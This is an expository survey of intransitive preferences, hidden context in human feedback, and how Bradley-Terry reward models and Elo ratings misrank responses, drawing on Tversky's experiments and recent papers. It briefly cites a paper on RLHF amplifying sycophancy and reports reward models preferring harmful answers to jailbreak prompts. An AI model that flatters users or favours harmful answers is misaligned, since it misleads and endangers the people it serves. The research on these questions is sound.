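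The equal scores are correct as averages, because each response has an average mark of 2 across the three groups. The scores would also be equal if every judge were indifferent, but here every judge has a firm preference in every pair. X beats Y by one point in two groups and loses by two points in the third, so its average lead is zero even though it wins most of the votes. This could not happen if the weights were normally distributed, because an average lead of zero would then always mean an even split.

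Noise in the choices weakens the cycle but doesn't remove it. If each group follows Bradley-Terry with the marks on its favorite attribute as scores, X beats Y with probability 73.1% in two groups and 11.9% in the third. The average is 52.7%, and by symmetry Y beats Z and Z beats X at the same rate. So pooled choices can violate even weak transitivity when each group satisfies Bradley-Terry.

Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that majorities cannot form a cycle if every item's value equals a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution. Both Bradley-Terry and Case V meet this condition. A cycle can occur only if the noise is related across items, as with the three groups, or differs in shape from item to item. The Efron dice, four dice with unusual numbers on their faces, are their example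 of noise that differs in shape. Each die beats the next with probability 2/3, and the last beats the first with the same probability, although every roll is independent.

### How likely cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, examine when a reward can represent majority preferences. They require only that, in every pair, the response most people prefer has the higher reward, whatever the size of the majority. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In any longer cycle, some three of the responses also form a cycle, so checking every set of three responses is enough.

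The standard says nothing about how well Bradley-Terry fits, because a reward can meet it even when strong transitivity fails.

People can rank three responses in six ways. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among these six rankings produce a cycle. The simulation treats every division as equally likely, so it does not estimate how often real populations have cyclic preferences.

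They also prove that the probability of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. In the simplest version of this theorem, each of at least three labelers independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three labelers can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these, or one in 18, give a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 responses, it exceeds 99%.

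Labelers who rank at random have no shared idea of quality, so Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to rankings that favor some responses over others, using the lottery described above, in which better responses have larger worths. But in a population that follows this lottery, pairwise shares satisfy Bradley-Terry exactly, so a single score fits perfectly and the population has no majority cycle. The cycles in the theorem occur among the majority votes of a panel of fixed size as the number of responses grows. For any given set of responses with unequal worths, a large enough panel would almost certainly show no cycle. The theorem also requires all worths to stay within a fixed range, so no response can be far worse than the rest, however many there are. It therefore shows that a small panel's majority votes will form a cycle somewhere in a long list of comparable responses, but it gives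 no evidence that differences in how people weight attributes make a population's preferences cyclic.

Even when some responses form a cycle, a majority can still prefer one response to each of the others. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51%. Under the same assumptions, though, such an overall winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three labelers, its probability falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

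### Hidden context in human feedback

Developers who train a reward model usually have no record of how annotators weighted the attributes in each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the annotator is, the instructions they followed, and lapses of attention.

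A Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context provably ranks items by their average win rate against the other items. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The fit makes each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Raising an item's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so the item with more wins must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a score for each item that can take any value.

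A ranking by average win rate can differ from a ranking by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If mentioning the grant takes one unit of value from 80% of users and gives the other 20% twenty units, it adds 3.2 units on average. But an answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't, so it receives the lower score.

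*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the win-rate ranking can also differ from the majority's choice. If three judges out of five rank A above B above C and the other two rank B above C above A, then A beats each rival 60% of the time. But B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so B has the highest average win rate, 70%, and gets the highest score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores still rank items by average value if hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution to every item. Varying weights violate the independence condition because they raise or lower the values of similar items together.

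In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the weights varied by design. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response for half of the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both, then scored pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. The combined model agreed with annotators' helpfulness judgments 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on helpfulness alone. These differences show that the hidden instruction matters, but they don't test the Borda result, since almost any compromise between the two objectives would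 score between the two single-objective models. The dataset also has only two responses per conversation, while the proof assumes a complete set of comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues examined what happens when some responses appear in the data more often than others. The fit then ranks responses by their win rate against the mix of responses the developer sampled. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size each follow a Bradley-Terry model. Response 1 has a score of 6 in the first group and 3 in the second, response 2 has scores of 1 and 9, and response 3 has a score of 4 in both. Response 2 has the highest average score and beats response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons. But response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, while response 2 does so in only 52.0%. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the fit ranks response 2 first. If it makes up 4%, the fit ranks response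 1 first, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

In the three-group cycle, sampling can determine the entire ranking. When X, Y and Z are equally common, they get equal scores. If Z is twice as common as each of the others, Y moves to the top because it usually beats Z, and X falls to the bottom because it usually loses to Z.

To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the win-rate ranking for 306 questions (about 20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough. They inferred each group's scores from the survey answers with a model of choice, without observing pairwise choices, so the figures depend on that model.

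### What pairwise choices reveal about the judges

Annotators can split evenly between two responses for different reasons. Every annotator may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or all may consider the two equal and pick one because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous choices between two options is enough to tell these cases apart.

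Asking each annotator the same question twice can separate lasting disagreement between people from variation within one person. If everyone chooses at random, two answers from the same annotator differ half the time, as do answers from two different annotators. If half the annotators firmly prefer each response, two annotators still differ half the time, but each annotator gives the same answer both times. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two rates measures lasting disagreement, and that an option to abstain reveals how many annotators have no preference. The method assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent apart from that person's stable tastes. Annotators will seem to have a firm preference if they remember their first answer and repeat it, or if their weights change over days but they answer twice within a minute.

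Identifying groups of judges is harder. Halpern, Micha and colleagues recall in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of judges can produce the same pairwise shares. The three-group cycle is an exception if every judge has a fixed ranking. The three majority shares add up to 200%, the most that fixed rankings allow, so every judge must agree with exactly two of the three majorities, and only the three rankings in the example do. But a single person who switched between these rankings at random would produce the same shares.

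*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers judges who weight attributes differently and each make one choice. If half have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits evenly whatever the weights are, so no analyst could recover them from pairwise choices. The example requires half the judges to prefer less of every attribute that the others want more of. It does not cover judges who all value accuracy and clarity but differ in emphasis, so it leaves open whether pairwise choices could reveal their weights.

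*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a more hopeful result. If a population consists of two groups that each follow Bradley-Terry, anonymous comparisons of at least five items almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes. Five items give ten proportions for nine unknowns, which are four scores for each group and the groups' relative size. Four items would give only six proportions for seven unknowns. The exceptions have zero probability, which Fang and colleagues describe as the difference between generic and strict identifiability. Two equal-sized groups with exactly opposite scores are one such exception, so the two results are compatible. The theorem assumes exactly two groups and exact knowledge of the proportions. With limited data, populations close to an exception would also be hard to tell apart.

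Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise choices never determine the correlations in Thurstone's full law. If judges rank three items at a time, the six possible rankings give five independent proportions, which are enough to determine them. The impossibility result assumes that every mean and correlation is free to vary. In the random-weights formula, the marks determine the correlations, and K attributes need only K means and K(K + 1)/2 variances and covariances, however many items there are. Pairwise choices among enough varied items can in principle determine these parameters, provided that someone has measured the marks and the average weights are not all zero.

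In general, one also cannot learn from anonymous choices which item has the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for judges who always choose the item they value more, so that a slight preference and a strong one produce the same answer. Shirali and colleagues show that the problem remains under Bradley-Terry, even though people then choose more consistently when they care more. If nine tenths of any population is replaced with people who are indifferent, and the remaining people's scores are multiplied by ten, the average scores stay the same but at least nine tenths of the choices become coin flips. Doing this with larger factors brings every pairwise share arbitrarily close to 50%, so no amount of data fixed in advance can guarantee the right ranking. Zhang and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming unlimited data and only two groups. Knowing which choices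 came from the same person also helps, because two choices per person are enough to estimate how much people differ in their relative valuation of two responses.

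## Choice rules that take attributes one at a time

The judges in the earlier examples add up each item's weighted marks and prefer the item with the higher total. People can also compare two items one attribute at a time, without totaling either one. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky argued that this is often easier, because comparing two candidates' intelligence is simpler than deciding what one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability are worth together. Someone choosing between two houses may feel that the differences in style and location cancel out, and then need only decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

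A judge who compares options by their total scores has a transitive ranking at any given moment, even if the attribute weights change later. Some rules that compare options one attribute at a time can produce intransitive choices.

### Ignoring small differences

Tversky describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the higher scorer. Otherwise the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced applicant. This rule is a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because it compares attributes in a fixed order, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter, and a semiorder because it treats small differences as ties.

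Suppose that a judge applies such a rule to these responses, going by accuracy unless the gap is one point or less, and otherwise by clarity:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| J | 7 | 9 |
| K | 8 | 7 |
| L | 9 | 5 |

J beats K and K beats L, because in both pairs the accuracy gap is small and the first response is clearer. But L beats J, because L is two points more accurate. The judge's preferences form a cycle even though the judge applies the same rule every time. If the judge makes a mistake in 5% of comparisons, each response beats the next one in the cycle 95% of the time. These three percentages add up to 285%, but the maximum for any mixture of fixed rankings is 200%.

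The cycle appears because small differences add up to a large one. In Tversky's example, a car buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089 and agrees to power steering, a radio and power brakes, since each adds little to the price. After several more extras the car costs $2,593, and the buyer would rather have the basic model. The same rule gives no cycle when the items are spaced differently. If every accuracy gap exceeds the threshold, the judge ranks by accuracy, and if none does, the judge ranks by clarity.

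The majority preferences can also stop forming cycles if the threshold varies. Suppose the largest accuracy gap the judge ignores is at least two points on 60% of occasions, between one and two points on 30%, and less than one point on 10%. J then beats K 90% of the time, K beats L 90% of the time, and J beats L 60% of the time. The ranking J, K, L agrees with every majority, but the rates violate both strong and moderate transitivity. Si used these same rates to show that some individuals must find certain pairs harder to compare, but a judge with a varying threshold produces them without finding any pair hard.

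### Counting attributes

In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May considered a person who prefers whichever item is better on more attributes. This rule can produce the Condorcet paradox from the previous section within one person, with three attributes in place of the three groups. If response X beats Y on accuracy and brevity, Y beats Z on accuracy and clarity, and Z beats X on clarity and brevity, the person prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

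Cycles can arise even when a judge considers the size of the difference on every attribute. A judge who counts attributes ignores those sizes, and a judge with a lexicographic semiorder ignores some attributes altogether. Suppose instead that a judge squares the difference in accuracy, multiplies the difference in clarity by 0.75, and picks the response with the larger result in its favor. J beats K by 1.5 to 1, and K beats L by the same margin. But L beats J by 4 to 3, because doubling the accuracy difference quadruples its effect.

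Tversky called this approach the additive difference model. The judge takes the difference on each attribute, transforms it with a continuous increasing function, and adds up the results. He proved that with two attributes, preferences are transitive only if the two functions are the same apart from the unit of measurement. With three or more, transitivity requires every function to be a straight line, and comparing differences then gives the same answer as comparing totals.

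He also showed that, with three or more attributes, a judge whose choice probability rises with the sum of the transformed differences satisfies strong transitivity whenever weak transitivity holds over the full range of possible items. If such a judge violates strong transitivity, there must therefore be a cycle among some possible items, though perhaps not among those in a particular experiment.

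### Elimination by aspects

Tversky proposed a different rule in 1972, elimination by aspects. The judge picks a desirable feature, or aspect, at random, with more important aspects more likely to come up, and eliminates every option that lacks it. If several options remain, the judge picks another aspect and continues. When there are only two options, an aspect that both have cannot decide between them, so

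P(A over B) = weight of aspects only A has / (weight of aspects only A has + weight of aspects only B has)

Suppose that response A is correct (weight 10) and brief (weight 1). A revised version, A+, is still correct and now cites its sources (weight 4), but it is no longer brief. Response B is clear (weight 11) and has none of the other aspects. A+ beats A with probability 4/5, or 80%, because both are correct and only citations and brevity affect the choice. A and B each win half the time. Strong transitivity therefore requires A+ to beat B at least 80% of the time, but it does so with probability 14/25, or 56%, the same pattern as in the example of the bicycles and the pony.

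Unlike the other two rules, elimination by aspects never produces a majority cycle. Aspects that two items share add equally to both items' total weights, so an item wins more than half the time exactly when its total is higher, and a ranking by total weight agrees with every majority. Moderate transitivity also holds, because the winner's margin over 50% depends on the difference in total weight divided by the weight of the aspects the items don't share.

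When a judge uses elimination by aspects, the pairwise choices look the same as if, before each one, the judge had drawn a random order of aspects and ranked all the items by the first aspect, breaking ties by the second, and so on. Each of these rankings is transitive, so elimination by aspects is one way for a person to switch between transitive orders. Such switching is also the main rival explanation for the cycles that Tversky reported in 1969.

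### Tversky's experiments with gambles and applicants

Tversky wanted to find out whether he could produce reliable cycles, and he designed his items to provoke them. In the first experiment he used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
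| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighboring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize, but to choose the one with the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates by showing them the four neighboring pairs and the extreme pair, a and e, three times each. To qualify, a student had to prefer the larger prize in at least three of the neighboring pairs and prefer e to a. Eight students qualified. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in every pair a total of 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

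Six of the eight students violated weak transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and the violation was statistically significant for five under Tversky's test. The first student's choices show the pattern clearly. Each figure is the share of choices in which the student took the row's gamble over the column's.

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
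| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

Each gamble beat the next one at least 75% of the time, but gamble a beat gamble e only 15% of the time. Overall, each gamble won between 46% and 54% of its comparisons. Because a Bradley-Terry fit must match those totals, it gives the gambles nearly equal scores and predicts a win rate between 44% and 56% for every pair. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that this student barely cared which gamble to play.

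The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students only the screening task. Of these, 13 met the criterion with the original gambles, compared with 6 when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning and 8 when he cut the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10.

In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the ranks might not be perfectly reliable. Applicants with more ability ranked lower on the other two attributes. Each student first compared all 45 pairs of ten applicants once. Fifteen students qualified for the main test because they mostly chose the less able applicant when the two were close in ability and mostly chose the more able one when the two were far apart.

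Tversky used these answers to estimate how large a difference in ability each student ignored, and assigned each student one of four new sets of five applicants, spaced to match. About two weeks later, the students compared every pair in their set three times. Going by the majority of the three answers, 14 of the 15 students had at least one cycle, and 30.7% of all groups of three applicants formed a cycle. Tversky's estimates implied 19.9% if weak transitivity held and 30.2% if the students used a lexicographic semiorder.

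The total alone is weak evidence, because random choices would make 25% of the sets cyclic. The position of the reversals is stronger evidence, because students chose the less able applicant in 140 of 180 judgments between neighbors (78%), but in only 2 of 45 judgments between the two extremes.

None of the students in the second experiment had noticed that their preferences were intransitive, and a few firmly denied it. One student who saw the record said there must have been a mistake, but called the lexicographic semiorder "a reasonable way to make choices" after hearing it explained.

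### The case for switching between transitive orders

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober dispute that such data show intransitive preferences. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the closer of two offered places to that day's classroom. The three classrooms give three different rankings of the meeting places by distance, so the professor's choices form the same two-to-one cycle as those of the three groups of judges, even though each day's ranking is transitive.

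Their alternative test checks whether some mixture of rankings could produce a person's choice rates. With up to five items, the rates pass if the percentages around every loop of three add up to between 100% and 200%. The professor's percentages add up to exactly 200%. Six of Tversky's eight students had rates that went beyond the limit in at least one loop, but only one student's excess was too large to attribute to chance, and another's was right at the 5% threshold.

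Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the gambling experiment with 18 unscreened Illinois undergraduates. They converted Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars and added two sets of gambles, one with equal expected values and one with prizes such as movie rentals. Each student compared every pair in every set 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same student, significantly violated the limits, but testing at the 5% level could produce that many violations by chance. They also reanalyzed 107 datasets that pooled answers across people and found four significant violations.

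Guo (2018) points out in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* that a person comparing five items in pairs can produce 1,024 patterns of preference, of which only 120 are rankings. Transitivity is therefore a demanding hypothesis, and data that fit it are informative. But a mixture can combine the 120 rankings in any proportions, which makes it much harder to contradict than a single ranking.

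### Replies and later evidence

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but objected to the test. Suppose someone compares A, B and C in 100 rounds, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds and making the opposite choice in every pair in the other 34. Every round is a cycle, yet each of the three rates is 66%, and their sum of 198% passes the test. Three transitive orders used about equally often would give almost the same rates. A researcher has to look at the whole set of choices in each round to tell these cases apart.

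The test also assumes that repeated choices are independent, as if the person drew a new ranking every time. Birnbaum checked this in the Illinois data and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, rounds close together resembled each other more than rounds far apart. He prefers a model in which true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials and people make occasional slips. The frequency of slips can be estimated by asking the same question twice. In 2007, he and Gutierrez had applied this model to choices by 327 people between gambles like Tversky's and estimated that only about 1% were truly intransitive on the three gambles they analyzed.

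Birnbaum also doubts that people use lexicographic semiorders. In one of his tests, the first gamble pays $4.25 or $3.25 and the second pays $7.25 or $1.25, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. Under a lexicographic semiorder, equal chances cannot decide the choice, so changing them together should make no difference. But he estimated that 95% of people prefer the first gamble when that chance is 5%, and only 7% do when it is 95%, so people evidently combine chances with prizes. He suspects that Tversky's cycles, if real, arose because two slightly different discs looked identical.

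More recent work strengthens the case for cycles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed Tversky's gambling experiment and four replications, with usable data from 90 people, and compared how well several models predicted each person's choice rates. For 26 people, the best-predicting model violated both weak transitivity and the limits for mixtures of rankings. For another 15, it violated only weak transitivity, so switching between transitive orders could still explain their choices. A transitive model did best for most of the others.

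Screening does not explain this result. Without the two studies that selected people for likely cycles, the best model still violated both conditions for 19 of 77 people. The proportion varied widely across studies, from none of the 18 Illinois students to 11 of 30 people in a 2010 experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues.

Ranyard and colleagues also used one set of a person's choices to predict cycles in another. They or the original experimenters predicted that 29 people would violate weak transitivity, and 20 of those people showed strong evidence of doing so, compared with 5 of the 31 people they predicted would not. A version of the additive difference model usually described the cyclic choices better than a threshold rule did. This result fits Birnbaum's doubts about semiorders, but it also suggests that people can make cyclic choices while using all the information.

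These comparisons still rely on choice rates and treat repeated choices as independent, so Birnbaum's objections apply to them too. The additive difference model also has the advantage of simplicity, with only two adjustable parameters, while the mixture model allows any combination of rankings. A mixture model with more structure might compete better.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choice frequencies to separate preferences from noise. In two datasets, they found that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations reflected genuinely intransitive preferences. This is evidence against explaining those violations as noise around a fixed transitive preference, but it does not obviously rule out that people's rankings change between choices. Overall, the evidence makes real cycles likely for a minority of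 people when the items are designed to provoke them, but gives little reason to expect cycles in most people's everyday choices.

### Why a single score can fail under either explanation

If the cycles are real, no ranking can match the option a person chooses more often in every pair, so no single-score model can fit. The model would still fail if the person were instead switching between rankings. Tversky's first student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These add up to 215%, but a mixture of rankings allows at most 200%. Changing one choice in 20 for each pair gives 65%, 55% and 80%, which add up to exactly 200%. In that mixture, a beats e 20% of the time, while strong transitivity requires at least 65%.

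Bradley-Terry may not fit even a person with one fixed ranking. Suppose someone ranks A above B above C but picks the lower-ranked option in 10% of comparisons, whichever pair it is. Then A beats B 90% of the time, and B beats C and A beats C equally often. From the first two rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time.

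## What a single-score fit returns when its assumption fails

Maximum likelihood returns normal-looking scores even when no set of scores can match the choice rates. Xing proves that the fit is unique, apart from the arbitrary zero point, as long as the compared pairs connect all the items and neither item in any compared pair always wins. The fitted scores define the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, as measured by the training loss.

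### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Suppose people choose A over B at a rate p and the model predicts a rate q. The average loss per comparison is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p. The excess over that minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence between the true and predicted rates is zero when the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. The same error gives a larger divergence when the true rate is near 0 or 1. In the original two-attribute example, the fit to all three pairs missed every rate by 15.2 percentage points. The resulting divergence is 0.13 nats for A+ against A, where the true rate is 98.7%, but only 0.05 nats for the tied pair.

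With several pairs, the fit minimizes the average divergence, weighting each pair by its share of the comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues proved this result, including for scores that a neural network computes from text, and tested it on artificial data. They altered choice rates that followed Bradley-Terry so that no scores could match them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. They then trained networks on both versions. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from about 0.25 to below 0.1 in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points with the original rates, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points with the altered ones. Scores that stabilize with more data are therefore no evidence that a single score is adequate.

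When the single-score assumption fails, the fitted scores depend on which pairs people compared. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that without transitivity, a player's Elo rating depends on who plays whom. The Elo system rates chess players with the Bradley-Terry formula and updates the ratings after every game. Even without transitivity, exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero, and it is the maximum likelihood estimate.

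### Ranking by total wins

When all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores rank the items by their total wins, because each item's predicted wins must equal its actual wins and a higher score means more predicted wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equality of predicted and actual wins back to Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it. These early proofs assumed that the choice rates came from a Bradley-Terry model, but the ranking result holds whatever people's preferences are like. A large victory over a weak item can therefore make up for a narrow defeat by a strong one, even when the model fits poorly.

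Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Ranking items by total wins then ranks them by the number of rivals they beat, which is a different voting rule, Copeland's. All the choices for a pair in such data favor the same item, so the best-fitting scores would be infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the scores finite by adding a small penalty on their squares, which preserves the ranking by wins. Majority votes can prevent some of the reversals described below, but they erase the difference between a 51% preference and a 99% one.

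The ranking result assumes that each response's score can be adjusted independently. A reward model computes scores from text, so changing one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the lower-ranked response.

### Splitting the log-odds into two parts

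Xing gives an example in which the most valuable item does not get the highest score. Items A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. The majority favors the more valuable item in every pair, which matches the ranking A, B, C. But strong transitivity fails because it requires A to beat C at least as often as B does, and A beats C less often.

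A method called HodgeRank shows what the fit does with these numbers. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, split pairwise data into a part that score differences can reproduce and a cyclic component that they cannot. The scores are those that minimize the sum of squared differences between the observed log-odds and the score differences. With three equally common pairs, one can find the split by hand. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds add up to e + 5e − e = 5e. Since score differences must add up to zero around the loop, the least-squares solution removes a third of the cycle sum from each step:

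| Step | Observed log-odds | Part that scores reproduce | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | e | −2e/3 | 5e/3 |
| B over C | 5e | 10e/3 | 5e/3 |
| C over A | −e | −8e/3 | 5e/3 |

Setting C's score to zero gives 8e/3 for A and 10e/3 for B, so B outranks A.

The two parts are perpendicular vectors, so their squared lengths add up to the total. The squared log-odds sum to 27e², of which the cyclic component accounts for 8.3e², or 31%. "Cyclic" means only that the log-odds do not sum to zero around a loop, so this component can be large without a majority cycle, and there is none here.

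Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the cyclic component as a certificate of reliability that should accompany any ranking. They also separate inconsistencies within loops of three items from those that appear only in longer loops, as can happen when some pairs were not compared. If most of the inconsistency lies within sets of similar items, the broad ranking may be sound even though the order of close neighbors is unreliable. People might have no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, and still nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

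Least squares and maximum likelihood agree closely only when the log-odds are small. Near an even split, the logistic curve is almost straight, and a change of d in the log-odds moves the probability by about d/4. Xing proves that the Bradley-Terry scores then approach the scores from a least-squares fit that weights each pair by how often people compared it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is about twice the squared error in the probability, or 2 × (d/4)² = d²/8. The average loss of the best possible scores therefore exceeds that of perfect predictions by about one eighth of the average squared cyclic component.

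In the example, that average is 25e²/9, so the rule predicts a loss of 0.35e². If e is 0.1, the rule gives 0.0035 and the exact loss is 0.0034, but if e is 0.4, the rule gives 0.056 and the exact loss is 0.042. In the original two-attribute example, where one of the log-odds is 4.36, the rule gives almost three times the true loss. The rule was off by only about a tenth in Xing's analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers.

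Some analysts choose the least-squares scores deliberately. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its Bradley-Terry scores as the projection of the log-odds onto score differences, with every pair weighted equally, so that the scores still have a clear meaning when the model is wrong. Scores defined this way do not depend on how often each pair appears, but they can still reverse a preference, as they do for A and B in Xing's example.

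### Reversals when every majority is right

The reversal also occurs at larger values of e, such as 0.4, where A beats each of B and C 59.9% of the time and B beats C 88.1% of the time. Solving the equations exactly gives scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 53.1% of the time, but the true rate is 40.1%. Over their two comparisons each, B has 1.28 expected wins and A has 1.20, because B beats C much more often than A does, which more than offsets B's disadvantage against A.

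Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) had already found a family of such cases in *On the Limitations of Elo*. Player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability g each, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability d, where g and d both exceed one half. Player 1's expected wins are 2g and player 2's are 1 − g + d, so the fit ranks player 2 first whenever d is greater than 3g − 1. For example, if player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent, the fit ranks player 2 first when player 2 beats player 3 more than 65% of the time. The reversal is impossible when g is two thirds or more.

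A single-score fit can also rank groups of responses in the wrong order when their rewards are averaged. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in two groups and preferences that Bradley-Terry cannot represent. The true log-odds between the groups favour one group overall, but the best-fitting rewards give that group the lower average.

### A reversal caused by trade-offs alone

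Xing's log-odds come from differences in attention, but the weights in the two-attribute example can produce the same result. A+ still scores 8.5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and B still scores 2 and 8, but A's accuracy rises from 8 to 8.1. The weight on accuracy still has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the slips are unchanged.

A is now worth 2 + 6.1w, where w is the weight on accuracy. Its lead over B is 12.1w − 6, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1.214, so A beats B 51.6% of the time. A+ leads A by 0.4w, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.108 once the slips are included. It therefore beats A 96.8% of the time, and it beats B 57.9% of the time, as before. The majority result in each pair matches the ranking A+, A, B, which is also the order of their average values, 5.25, 5.05 and 5.

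The total wins give a different order:

| Response | Expected wins in two comparisons | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 0.968 + 0.579 = 1.55 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.421 + 0.484 = 0.90 | 0 |
| A | 0.032 + 0.516 = 0.55 | −0.54 |

The model ranks B above A and predicts that A beats B only 36.8% of the time. A has a low score because the dataset happens to include a slightly better version of it, which beats it almost every time. The annotators didn't overlook anything, and their majority judgments are correct.

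The reversal also persists when A improves. Raising A's accuracy to 8.3 increases its win rate against B to 54.8%, but B still has more total wins. A overtakes B only when its accuracy reaches about 8.39, by which point A is nearly identical to A+. With A back at 8.1, adding a fourth response, B+, with marks of 2 and 8.5, puts A ahead of B even though A, B and the annotators stay the same. B+ beats B 98.7% of the time, just as A+ beats A, so A has 0.99 expected wins in three comparisons and B has 0.92.

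Language models often generate near-duplicate responses to the same prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so that similar responses share their weight. It then ranks responses by weighted win rate. In the example without B+, this helps, but not enough. If A and A+ each receive a quarter of the weight and B receives half, and comparing a response with itself counts as a tie, B's weighted win rate is 47.6% and A's is 39.1%. The method guarantees stability only for sufficiently close duplicates, and only if choice rates change gradually as responses change. Here, A and A+ have similar marks, but people can easily tell which is better.

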